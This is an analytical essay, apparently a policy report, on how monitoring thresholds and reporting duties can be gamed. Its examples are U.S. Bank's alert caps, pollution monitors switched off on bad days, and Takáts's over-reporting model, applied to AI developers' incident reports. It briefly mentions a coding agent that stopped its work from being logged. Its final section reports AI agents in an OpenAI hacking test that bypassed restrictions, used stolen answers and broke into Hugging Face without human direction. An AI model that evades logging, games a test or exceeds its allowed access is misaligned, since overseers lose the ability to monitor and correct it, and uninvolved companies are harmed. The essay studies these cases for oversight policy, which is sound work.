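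A consultant later concluded that unread forms at U.S. Bank from June 2009 to December 2011 should have led to about 77 reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). The reporting duty extends to what a bank has reason to suspect, and even an unread referral from its own staff would seem to give it a reason. Banks normally have 30 days to report after "initial detection" of an incident, though, and a bank might argue that it has detected nothing in a form nobody has opened. No court decided the point, because U.S. Bank settled.

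The queries also skipped any account that had raised an alert in the previous 90 days, even if that alert had led to a report. The skipped accounts therefore included those most likely to deserve attention. A review of three queries, cited by FinCEN, found that the rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

### Discovery and penalties

The caps lasted at least five years. They began to come to light in February 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting alerts. The chance of discovery had been low even though a resident regulator supervised the bank and the law required it to test its own program. AI developers currently face much less supervision.

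Under a 2015 agreement with the OCC, the bank re-examined past transactions with the restrictions removed. The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts, 431 to Western Union transfers and 162 to high-risk customers and cash services. About 9% of the new alerts led to reports, well below the rates in the earlier tests, as one would expect when a review moves further below the old threshold. The re-examination generally covered periods of about six months, so the 2,121 late reports are probably a small part of what the bank failed to report.

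The $613 million settlement in February 2018 consisted of $453 million in forfeited money, $75 million for the OCC, $70 million for FinCEN and $15 million for the Federal Reserve, according to infonews.ca's *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges*. Prosecutors also filed two felony charges but agreed to defer them for two years.

Only one of the charges concerned the monitoring program. The other involved Scott Tucker, a payday lender who laundered money from an illegal business through the bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, an investigator told supervisors in September 2011 that Tucker hid "behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of his accounts but filed no report until prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013. Meanwhile, another $176 million from Tucker's business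 flowed in. The settlement therefore doesn't show what the alert caps alone would have cost the bank.

In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

### Measured evidence from air pollution

A prosecution shows what one bank did but not how common the behavior is, because most successful evasion never reaches a court. Air pollution is easier to study, since satellites can observe the air even when ground monitors are off. State and local governments, not companies, run most of the ground monitors, but they have a similar incentive because a county that exceeds federal pollution limits faces expensive new restrictions.

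Many American monitoring sites measure particulate pollution only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's fine-particle pollution had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and disappeared when recent readings were far below it.

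Few other causes could follow a six-day cycle, and Zou's further checks also point to the monitoring schedule as the cause. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day. After 490 sites shut down during the study, the gap around them closed, mainly because pollution rose on the days they would have monitored. Local officials seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on monitored days than on other days.

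People produced this gap by polluting less on monitored days. They didn't need to tamper with the monitors, which accurately recorded unusually clean days. An AI developer that checked its internal agents on a known schedule could get equally misleading results if engineers saved their riskiest work for other days. More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou still found signs of gaming at some of those sites, particularly those far from a daily monitor.

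*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) studied whether agencies switch off a monitor when they expect bad air. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter and disregards the missing days. State agencies often forecast pollution as well as measure it, so they know in advance which readings are likely to count against them.

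The researchers began with a monitor on a firehouse roof in Jersey City. It had stopped working for 13 days in September 2013, including during the "Bridgegate" traffic jams, which officials caused by deliberately closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but the monitor also recorded less data around pollution alerts, which are public warnings that officials based on their own forecasts. It normally recorded data on 88% of scheduled days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by nearly 29 percentage points, or about a third, on the day of the alert and the day before. When the researchers moved the alerts to random dates, only 1.4% of 5,000 trials produced as large a change in the week around an alert.

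The same test flagged 11.7% of 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Chance alone would flag about 5%, so roughly 90 more monitors were flagged than chance would explain. Most monitors showed no change around alerts, which suggests the problem was concentrated in certain places. Flagged monitors were more common in counties that had violated federal limits, and many clustered in 14 metropolitan areas.

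EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies might simply take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This could account for the missing readings that began a few days before an alert. It fits less well with the Jersey City monitor, where the largest drop in reporting came on the alert day and the day before, when preparations should have been nearly complete. It also doesn't explain why flagged monitors were more common where a bad reading could have serious consequences. The statistics can't show why a technician switched off a particular monitor, but the missing readings make the air look cleaner whatever the reason.

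Putting a monitor under outside control does not necessarily prevent this kind of bias. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*) studied a Chinese reform that moved pollution monitoring from local governments to private firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began giving more contracts to the firms that monitored them. They found that after such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measures did not change.

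### Telling evasion from ordinary tuning

An AI developer whose monitor flags 10,000 harmless sessions a month has a good reason to raise the alarm threshold, because it has a limited number of reviewers. Any threshold misses some cases, so missed cases alone don't prove evasion. U.S. Bank could have made these arguments in 2004, when it was following its vendor's advice.

Some of the later evidence supports the bank's argument for favoring queries over the scoring tool. The consultant estimated that raising the tool's monthly cap from 500 to 1,000 would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. If the lower cap applied throughout that period, investigators would have had to review about 16,500 more alerts, and only about one in 30 would have led to a report. A manager with 30 investigators could reasonably have assigned them to other work.

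The capped queries are much harder to defend, because about half the cases just under their limits led to reports. A bank that finds so many reportable cases needs more investigators, and this one could have hired them. After the scandal, it expanded its anti-money-laundering staff until it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. FinCEN had already told the industry that it viewed capping alerts to suit staff numbers as reckless. A staffing limit therefore explains a backlog for a while, but it is a weak excuse once managers know what is in the backlog and decide not to hire.

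Evidence of what managers knew is usually the most informative. Memos, test results and regulators' warnings can show that they understood a threshold was missing reportable cases. So can a difference between the reasons they gave each other and those they recorded for outsiders, as in U.S. Bank's minutes. By contrast, a developer behaves as an honest engineer would if it estimates how many serious sessions its new threshold will miss, records that estimate, and gives officials the same figure.

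The date of a change can reveal an undocumented motive. Honest tuning usually follows evidence about false positives, such as a review in which analysts found almost nothing just above the threshold, or a software update that shifted all the scores. A change looks more suspicious if it follows a rise in confirmed serious cases or comes shortly before an inspection. U.S. Bank ended its tests five months after an employee reported rates of 30% to 80%. But timing can mislead, because a sudden surge in alerts often exposes a badly chosen threshold, and many AI developers will have legitimate reasons to adjust their monitors as the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January. Investigators should therefore check both the number and content of alerts before the change.

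It also matters whether the company measured what it missed after raising the threshold. A developer trying to choose a good threshold needs to know what a higher one leaves out, and it can learn a lot from a small sample, as U.S. Bank did from 47 cases. Failing to check after a large change suggests either carelessness or a preference for not knowing. But measurement doesn't clear a company by itself. U.S. Bank tested for about five years and was condemned for doing so little with the results.

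A company that never tests will leave less evidence of what it knew. American bank law partly offsets this advantage, because in civil cases FinCEN can prove a willful violation by showing reckless disregard or willful blindness, without proving a bad motive. Even so, some of the strongest evidence against U.S. Bank came from its own tests, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to start testing.

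## When do more reports tell the authorities less?

While U.S. Bank was capping its alerts, American banks as a group were filing a growing number of suspicious activity reports. FinCEN suspected that many banks were filing to protect themselves. In a 2005 review quoted by Takáts, it worried that banks were reporting "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The earlier example of a company with 1,000,000 sessions a month showed how officials can receive more reports than they can triage. Takáts identified a second problem, which hiring more officials would not solve. If a company reports everything, officials learn nothing from the fact that it reported a particular case.

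### How a bank comes to cry wolf

Takáts's model has one money transfer, one bank and one government, and it runs in five stages:

1. Chance determines whether the transfer is money laundering, which has probability α (alpha), or legal. Laundering is the less likely of the two, so α is below one half.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal, either high or low. The signal is right with probability δ (delta), which is above one half.
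3. A bank that has seen the signal decides whether to report the transfer, which costs it c.
4. The government sees whether a report has arrived, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It can also investigate transfers that the bank did not report.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines the bank for reporting a legal transfer.

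Suppose α is 10% and δ is 90%. Out of 1,000 such transfers, the bank would on average see:

| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 90 | β1 = 50% |
| Low | 10 | 810 | β0 = 1.2% |

The last column gives the posterior probabilities, meaning the chance of laundering once the bank knows the signal:

β1 = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

β0 = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

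If the bank reports only high signals, the government investigates reported transfers much harder than the rest. Takáts measures the government's effort by the probability that it uncovers the truth, and assumes that the cost rises with the square of the effort, so the best effort is proportional to the chance of laundering. If the effort equals that chance, the government uncovers the truth about 50% of the 180 reported transfers and 1.2% of the 820 others. It proves 45 of the 100 laundering cases, almost all from reports.

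After a low signal, reporting costs the bank c, and silence costs it β0 × I0 × F on average, where I0 is the government's effort on unreported transfers. The earlier reporting rule still applies, with I0 as the chance of discovery. If a report costs $1,000, silence costs more than reporting once the fine exceeds about $6.7 million (1,000/0.0122²). The bank then reports all 1,000 transfers, whether the signal is low or high.

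A report now carries no information, because a reported transfer has a 10% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew was the chance for any transfer. The government therefore investigates every transfer with an effort of 10% and proves 10 of the 100 cases. Even if it spread its old budget evenly over all 1,000 transfers, it would prove only about 21. The government would also have proved 10 if the bank had never monitored or reported at all, so the bank has paid to produce 1,000 reports that add nothing.

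Takáts calls this outcome "crying wolf". A very small fine also fails because it gives the bank no reason to monitor. Prosecutions therefore rise at first as the fine increases, then fall. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report.

A bank can also start reporting everything without any change in the fine, because its expected loss depends on I0 as well as F. Suppose laundering becomes 50% more harmful, perhaps because terrorists start to use it, and the government investigates 50% harder in response. The fine at which the bank starts reporting everything falls from $6.7 million to about $4.5 million, so a bank facing a $5 million fine would go from 180 reports to 1,000.

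### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that a report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. If the bank could mark each report "high" or "low", officials could concentrate on the 180 transfers marked "high" and again prove 45 cases, even if the bank reported all 1,000. The other 820 reports would cost the bank $820,000 to file, but they would not make the 180 harder to find. Takáts's bank would have no reason to mislabel a report, because any report protects it from the fine.

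Takáts also assumes that nobody can reconstruct the bank's signal afterward. If a bank doesn't report a transfer that later proves to be laundering, it cannot show a court that the signal was low, so its fine depends on the outcome rather than on what it knew. The bank therefore has a reason to report even when it has little suspicion.

The number of reports jumps suddenly from 180 to 1,000 because there are only two signals. With a continuous score, as in the earlier example, the number grows gradually as the penalty rises.

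Finally, Takáts assumes that banks are honest informants who find reporting costly but have nothing to hide. Some banks have been less honest than that, as U.S. Bank's dealings with Scott Tucker showed.

### The American figures

Takáts tested the model against American data from the years after suspicious activity reports began in 1996. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

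The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Prosecutions peaked before the Patriot Act of 2001 strengthened the rules and before FinCEN imposed its first fine. Takáts can reply that other measures of fines had been rising since 1996. But the prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense, so they would leave out a drug trafficking conviction that a report helped secure. The comparison also assumes that the true amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which nobody can measure precisely. With only a few years of national totals, it is hard to separate the effect of excessive reporting from a change in prosecutors' priorities after the September 11 attacks.

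### Why Dutch banks reported less

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) contrasts the United States with the Netherlands. Both had moved from fixed reporting rules toward letting banks judge what to report, partly to reduce useless reports. Unger and van Waarden write that in most countries that made this change, reports multiplied and their quality fell. American banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007.

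In the Netherlands, reports from everyone except money-transfer businesses fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference mainly to penalties and legal culture. The maximum Dutch fine for not reporting was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for €175 to €11,250. American authorities had fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN AMRO, itself a Dutch bank, $80 million. Dutch officials had also written the reporting criteria together with the banks' trade associations, so banks had less reason to fear an unexpected interpretation.

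The Dutch authority could also learn more from a short report than it contained, because analysts compared each report with police, tax and social security records before deciding whether to pass it to prosecutors. A jewelry purchase by someone with a very low declared income, for example, would stand out. In 2007 the analysts judged 48% of banks' reports to be suspicious. Checking reports against other records supplies some of the information that Takáts assumes a report cannot convey, but it reduces citizens' privacy somewhat.

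The Dutch numbers have other possible explanations. In 2005 the government raised one of the reporting thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports whatever the banks thought about penalties. The excluded money-transfer businesses filed 88% of all reports in 2007, and with them included the total rose that year. The researchers had a reason to leave them out, since two large firms had just come under the reporting duty. The rise in convictions is also hard to interpret, because money laundering became a separate crime in Dutch law only in 2001 and prosecutors may still have been learning to use the new law. The Dutch case shows that a country can get useful reports with small fines, but it is weaker evidence that the small fines made the reports useful.

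### Overload in Italy

Italy made a similar change in 2009. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied how banks responded, using 412 observations of Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012. They compared the number of reports in each province with the number of crimes that produce dirty money, such as drug trafficking and fraud, to estimate how much evidence banks required before reporting a customer. By this measure, banks required less evidence each year, while reports grew faster than the banks' loans and deposits. The researchers conclude that Italian banks were probably crying wolf.

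The study's regressions add little support. The measure of required evidence is calculated from the number of reports, so it would fall when reports rose, whatever the banks' reasons for filing them. The text also describes a negative relationship between this measure and money laundering, but the results table shows a positive one.

The share of reports that the Italian authority dismissed is more direct evidence. It rose from 7.5% of the laundering reports analyzed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, as one would expect if banks had begun to send weaker ones. But it then fell to 4.0% in 2011 and was 5.4% in 2012. The researchers credit a new computer system that helped the authority process reports faster. Faster processing could explain a shorter queue, but it is less clear why it would lead analysts to dismiss fewer reports.

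The share of reports that the authority had received but not analyzed rose from about 8% in 2008 to 37% in 2011, then fell back to 8% in 2012 with the new system. The Italian data are therefore better evidence that officials ran out of capacity to triage reports than that the reports became less informative. Gara and colleagues, who studied inspections of Italian banks, likewise found that the number of reports could increase without a fall in quality.

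### Millions of reports, and some still useful

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions alone filed more than 2.19 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). That is about three times as many as banks and similar institutions filed in 2008.

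Investigators still consult reports often, which suggests that they have not lost all their information. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. These filings include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports.

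The gap between those two percentages suggests that investigators use reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect. Excessive reporting harms that use much less than it harms the search for new suspects, where every additional weak report makes the strong ones harder to notice. An investigator who searches for a name doesn't have to read the millions of reports about other people, and a weak report about the right person may supply a useful account number. The figures don't measure how often the filings helped, since a person may appear in a routine cash report that contributed nothing to the case. In five FBI programs, the subjects of investigations appeared in at most about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or roughly 0.4%. Other agencies use the data too, so the remaining 99.6% may still be useful.

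American regulators have nevertheless decided that banks file too many low-value reports. In October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to common questions about the reporting duty, which FinCEN (2025) presented as part of an effort to "de-prioritize low-value activity". RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) says that banks need not report a transaction merely because it is close to the $10,000 level that triggers a cash report, and that they must have evidence that the customer was trying to avoid that level. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that banks don't have to file a new report every 90 days about continuing activity, although many had treated this as a requirement.

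Banks also no longer need to document a decision not to report. The National Credit Union Administration's copy of the answers (NCUA, 2025) states that the law contains no such requirement or expectation. Norton Rose Fulbright calls this a reversal of longstanding guidance.

The reporting rule shows why that change could matter. If documenting a decision not to report costs w, silence costs the bank pqF + w, and the cutoff for reporting becomes:

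p > (c − w)/(qF)

When explaining a decision not to report takes as long as writing the report, c equals w and the cutoff is zero, so the bank may as well report everything. Removing the need for a written explanation raises the cutoff without changing any penalty. But a bank that wanted to follow U.S. Bank's example could now leave less of a record.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader change that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity (FinCEN, 2026). Once a bank had established a proper program, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In the model's terms, this would lower the expected penalty for a single missed case. The reporting requirements themselves would not change, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT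 Program* (2026).

The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The 2025 fiscal year ended before regulators published their answers, so its totals can't show whether banks have started to file less.

### Defensive reporting or dumping?

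Takáts's bank sends 1,000 reports because it fears a fine. This is defensive reporting, because the bank isn't trying to hide anything. It would be dumping if a company sent the same 1,000 reports to bury an important one, or to be able to say later that the authorities knew about a danger and were responsible for dealing with it. An official who only counts reports can't tell defensive reporting from dumping.

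One way to distinguish defensive over-reporting from an attempt to bury a serious report is to ask how the company would feel if officials could immediately find its most serious report. A defensive reporter would lose nothing it was trying to protect, and might even be relieved, since a report protects it better if officials act on it than if they overlook it. A company trying to bury the report would have wasted the money it spent on filing the extra ones.

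Investigators can't observe that reaction directly, but they can look for evidence of it:

- messages in which managers discuss hiding a report among others, or timing a large batch to arrive with it;
- a difference between internal and external descriptions, such as an incident that executives treated as an emergency and the company reported in the same standard wording as trivial ones;
- scores or severity ratings that the company used internally and removed before sending its reports;
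- refusal to help officials sort the reports when helping would cost almost nothing.

Messages about hiding a report would come closest to proof. The other signs could have innocent causes, such as a lawyer's habit of using the same cautious wording everywhere, and would be more persuasive in combination. The best evidence that a company was trying to shift responsibility would be what it did after reporting. If it stopped investigating a danger it could have fixed itself, and later cited the report in its defense, it probably meant the report to shift blame.

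Burying a report also has to be worth the cost. Suppose officials can read 1,000 reports a month, chosen at random, and one company sends them all. One of its reports would cost the company d if officials read it. Sending 1,000 reports guarantees that they will. If the company sends a larger number, N, the chance falls to 1,000/N. The company saves d × (1 − 1,000/N) on average and pays c × (N − 1,000) for the additional reports, so dumping pays if:

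d > c × N

Hiding a serious report among 25,000 that cost $20,000 each pays only if the serious one could lead to a loss of more than $500 million. If software can write each report for $200, that threshold falls to $5 million. High reporting costs therefore discourage dumping, and automation removes much of that protection.

There is little direct evidence that companies dilute their reports on purpose. Unger and van Waarden suggest that banks might do so to protect their customers, but they document no bank that did, and they point out that a bank could hardly advertise such a service. Neither Takáts nor the Italian researchers give an example, and fear of penalties is enough to explain the floods of reports they describe. None of these studies draws on internal records like the memos and minutes that exposed U.S. Bank.

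Corporate disclosure is just as ambiguous. Takáts cites research showing that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. Lawyers may have added the pages out of caution, or executives may have wanted to make bad news harder to find, and the page count is consistent with both motives. Defensive reporting is therefore the better-supported explanation for a flood of reports, and an accusation of dumping needs evidence of intent.

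### How far the model fits AI developers

Besides a yes-or-no signal, an AI developer can send the monitor's score, the session transcript and the log of the agent's actions, and officials could use their own AI system to read them all. Whoever designs the reporting form therefore decides whether the main assumption behind Takáts's result holds. California's short form is close to the model because it doesn't ask for scores, transcripts or logs.

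A developer's signal is also easier to verify later. If the company has kept the transcript and the monitor version it used, an investigator can rerun the monitor and check whether the session scored 0.93. A developer that stayed silent about a low-scoring session could then defend itself with evidence, which Takáts's bank cannot do. This should reduce the pressure to report everything, provided that courts and regulators accept a low score as a defense. Being able to rerun the monitor would also make silence about a high-scoring session riskier.

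Other parts of the model fit better. The reporting penalties in the American laws target failures to report, and a weak report sent in good faith carries no obvious penalty. Developers will also often be unsure whether a session indicates a threat, because a question about a dangerous pathogen could come from a student or someone planning an attack.

AI developers are less likely than banks to flood officials with reports, because only a few companies train frontier models. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, so one bank's restraint makes almost no difference to the total. If one frontier developer sent thousands of weak reports, officials would know which company to contact, and the company's own serious reports would be among those they overlooked. Under the incident duties now in force, a company that files a report also states that it believes it has had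 a critical safety incident. Few developers would want to make that statement 25,000 times, even in confidence. An alert duty would remove this restraint, because a company can forward an alert without admitting anything.

The assumption of honesty fits some AI incidents much better than others. When a customer uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the developer is in roughly the position of a bank with a criminal client. It may fear embarrassment or lost business, but somebody else committed the offense. The same is largely true when AI companies report users who create child abuse material. Requiring scores and transcripts in such reports would probably prevent most of the dilution, since the developer would have little reason to falsify them.

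When a developer's own model deceives its overseers, the developer may be responsible for the harm, because it trained the model, chose the monitor and decided how much access to give the agent. A detailed report could be evidence against the company, so the company has a reason to describe a grave incident in the same bland terms as a minor one. Asking for more detail is then less reliable, because the company chooses which details to include. In the case of the coding agent that stopped its work from being logged, even an honest developer could attach only the surrounding records, since the hour in question was never logged.

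## Have AI companies reported too little or too much so far?

AI companies have reported too little in some cases and too much in others. OpenAI told the police about too few dangerous users in 2025, judged by the standard it later adopted. In the same year, Amazon sent the American clearinghouse for child abuse reports more than a million reports, 99.6% of which were false positives. The breach at Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, probably fell outside the state reporting laws. There is no good evidence that any company in these cases hid something the law required it to report.

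These cases involve AI companies, unlike the evidence from banks and air pollution, but only the Hugging Face breach tests the new duties to report critical safety incidents. California won't publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many the state has received.

### OpenAI's referrals to the police

In June 2025 an automated monitor at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at home and at the local secondary school, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

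The monitor flagged the account in June. The account went unreported because of the rule OpenAI applied afterward, not because of the alarm threshold. In a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before contacting the police.

According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint, some employees had wanted to alert the police at the time because they saw the user's descriptions of gun violence as a sign of possible real violence, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. That summer, staff from several departments met to settle the criteria for referrals, using about 10 cases. The investigations team wanted to contact the police far more often than the then-typical 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly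 in line with the views of chief executive Sam Altman. The company also worried that police arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

Two cases show how hard it could be for OpenAI to decide whether to contact the police. It contacted them about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but not about a teenager in Texas who role-played one in detail and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as OpenAI's employees knew, the Texas teenager had not committed any violence, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. Nor does the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone prove that the company's criteria were wrong. To judge the criteria, OpenAI would have to find out how often users with similar conversations went on to commit violence.

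The reporting rule, p > c/(qF), predicts few referrals from a company in OpenAI's position. No law required it to contact the police, so F, its loss if somebody discovered a missed case, included no fine for staying silent. The cost of a referral, c, included the risk that users would stop trusting ChatGPT with private thoughts. OpenAI's lawyers may have been protecting users, the business or both, since both interests favored making few referrals. U.S. Bank's managers had a legal duty to report and hid how they were avoiding it. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker, and it is more consistent with the company having set itself a narrow rule than with a scheme to avoid reporting.

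OpenAI has since loosened the rule. According to O'Leary, a user may now count as an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

The old criteria may have been stricter than that description suggests. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned the account for discussing an attack on a famous real-world mall. If so, the user had named a target, and reviewers must have decided that some other criterion wasn't met. Outsiders may soon be able to check, because on December 3 a federal judge in California ordered the release of the conversations with only narrow redactions.

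### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. User growth is unlikely to explain an increase that large, but OpenAI may also have changed what it counts as a referral.

Fear of liability is one possible explanation. Victims' families, survivors and the British Columbia government have sued OpenAI, and Canadian ministers summoned its officials to Ottawa. But according to O'Leary's letter, the work with outside experts dates to "several months" before late February, so by the company's account the criteria began to change before the shooting. Better judgment and greater fear would both have increased referrals, so the total isn't enough to distinguish their effects.

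The total also doesn't show how accurate the referrals were, since 150 of the 200 could have been real plots, or only five. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no figures for arrests or charges, made no comparison with earlier quarters, and didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were disrupting violent plans and linked to two news stories as support. One concerned a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The case could be a success for the new criteria, but it also shows how a referral can harm the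 person it concerns and why the police need the full transcript.

Two hundred referrals a quarter, spread across different police forces, would hardly overwhelm them, so it would be misleading to call this over-reporting even if many prove unfounded. It is more useful to ask how many dangerous users the company still leaves out. OpenAI has begun reviewing past cases, according to a statement from the AI minister's office reported by Narcity. If the review covers cases that the old criteria excluded, it would work much like a below-threshold test. OpenAI has also promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but as Rijo observed, it has left itself free to decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

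### What Canada has proposed

All these referrals were voluntary, and Canada's main legislative response, Bill C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act), would not clearly make them compulsory. The government introduced the bill on June 10, 2026. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, about content suggesting that someone will cause death or serious harm, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would also have to report their own criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

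DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the bill's transparency provisions as requiring companies to publish policies and statistics instead of reporting incidents. The bill is therefore closer to requiring companies to explain their reporting rules than to requiring them to report each case. Even so, this could have mattered in 2025, because a regulator who read OpenAI's criteria in advance could have objected to them before anyone was hurt. The public learned about the criteria only after the shooting.

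When a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, chatbot companies would have a more immediate duty to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available. This would give them a way to respond to a worrying conversation that doesn't justify calling the police.

Critics fear that the bill would instead push companies to report too much to protect themselves from penalties. An opinion piece, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. But the bill includes a due diligence defense, according to DLA Piper. A company that followed the guidelines and recorded its reasons might be able to defend a decision not to call the police, which the bank in Takáts's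 model could not do. How much protection this gives will depend on how precise the guidelines are.

The bill still needs approval from both chambers, and a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). As of December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicted changes, so the provisions on notifying the police could still become stricter or weaker.

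### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which were supposed to be taking an internal test of their hacking skills. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that no human directed the attack.

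Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require actual harm, and the known damage was far too small to qualify, though a reader might expect the law to have been written for such an event. Loss of control seems the most natural description of what happened, but nobody was hurt. The remaining category, deception, has several conditions, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined whether the breach met them. The table draws mainly on that analysis and treats the subversion of controls as a separate condition.

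| Condition in SB 53 | Reason to think the breach met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | They bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them | Breaking through a restriction is not necessarily deception |
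| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The attack began during a test of offensive hacking |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company without human direction | Nobody was injured, and the financial harm fell far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it |

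Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The agents' conduct resembles a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which SB 53 lists, but the law also requires a link to harm on an enormous scale. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law required a report, and that arguably it did not.

All four conditions must also be met together, which makes the category narrower than any single condition would. If a lawyer thought each condition had a 70% chance of being met, and treated the judgments as independent, the chance that all four were met would be only 24%. In practice the judgments would overlap, but a company could still think each condition was probably met and conclude that it probably had nothing to report.

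California reached the same result, saying the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, instead of vetoing it in favor of a narrower one.

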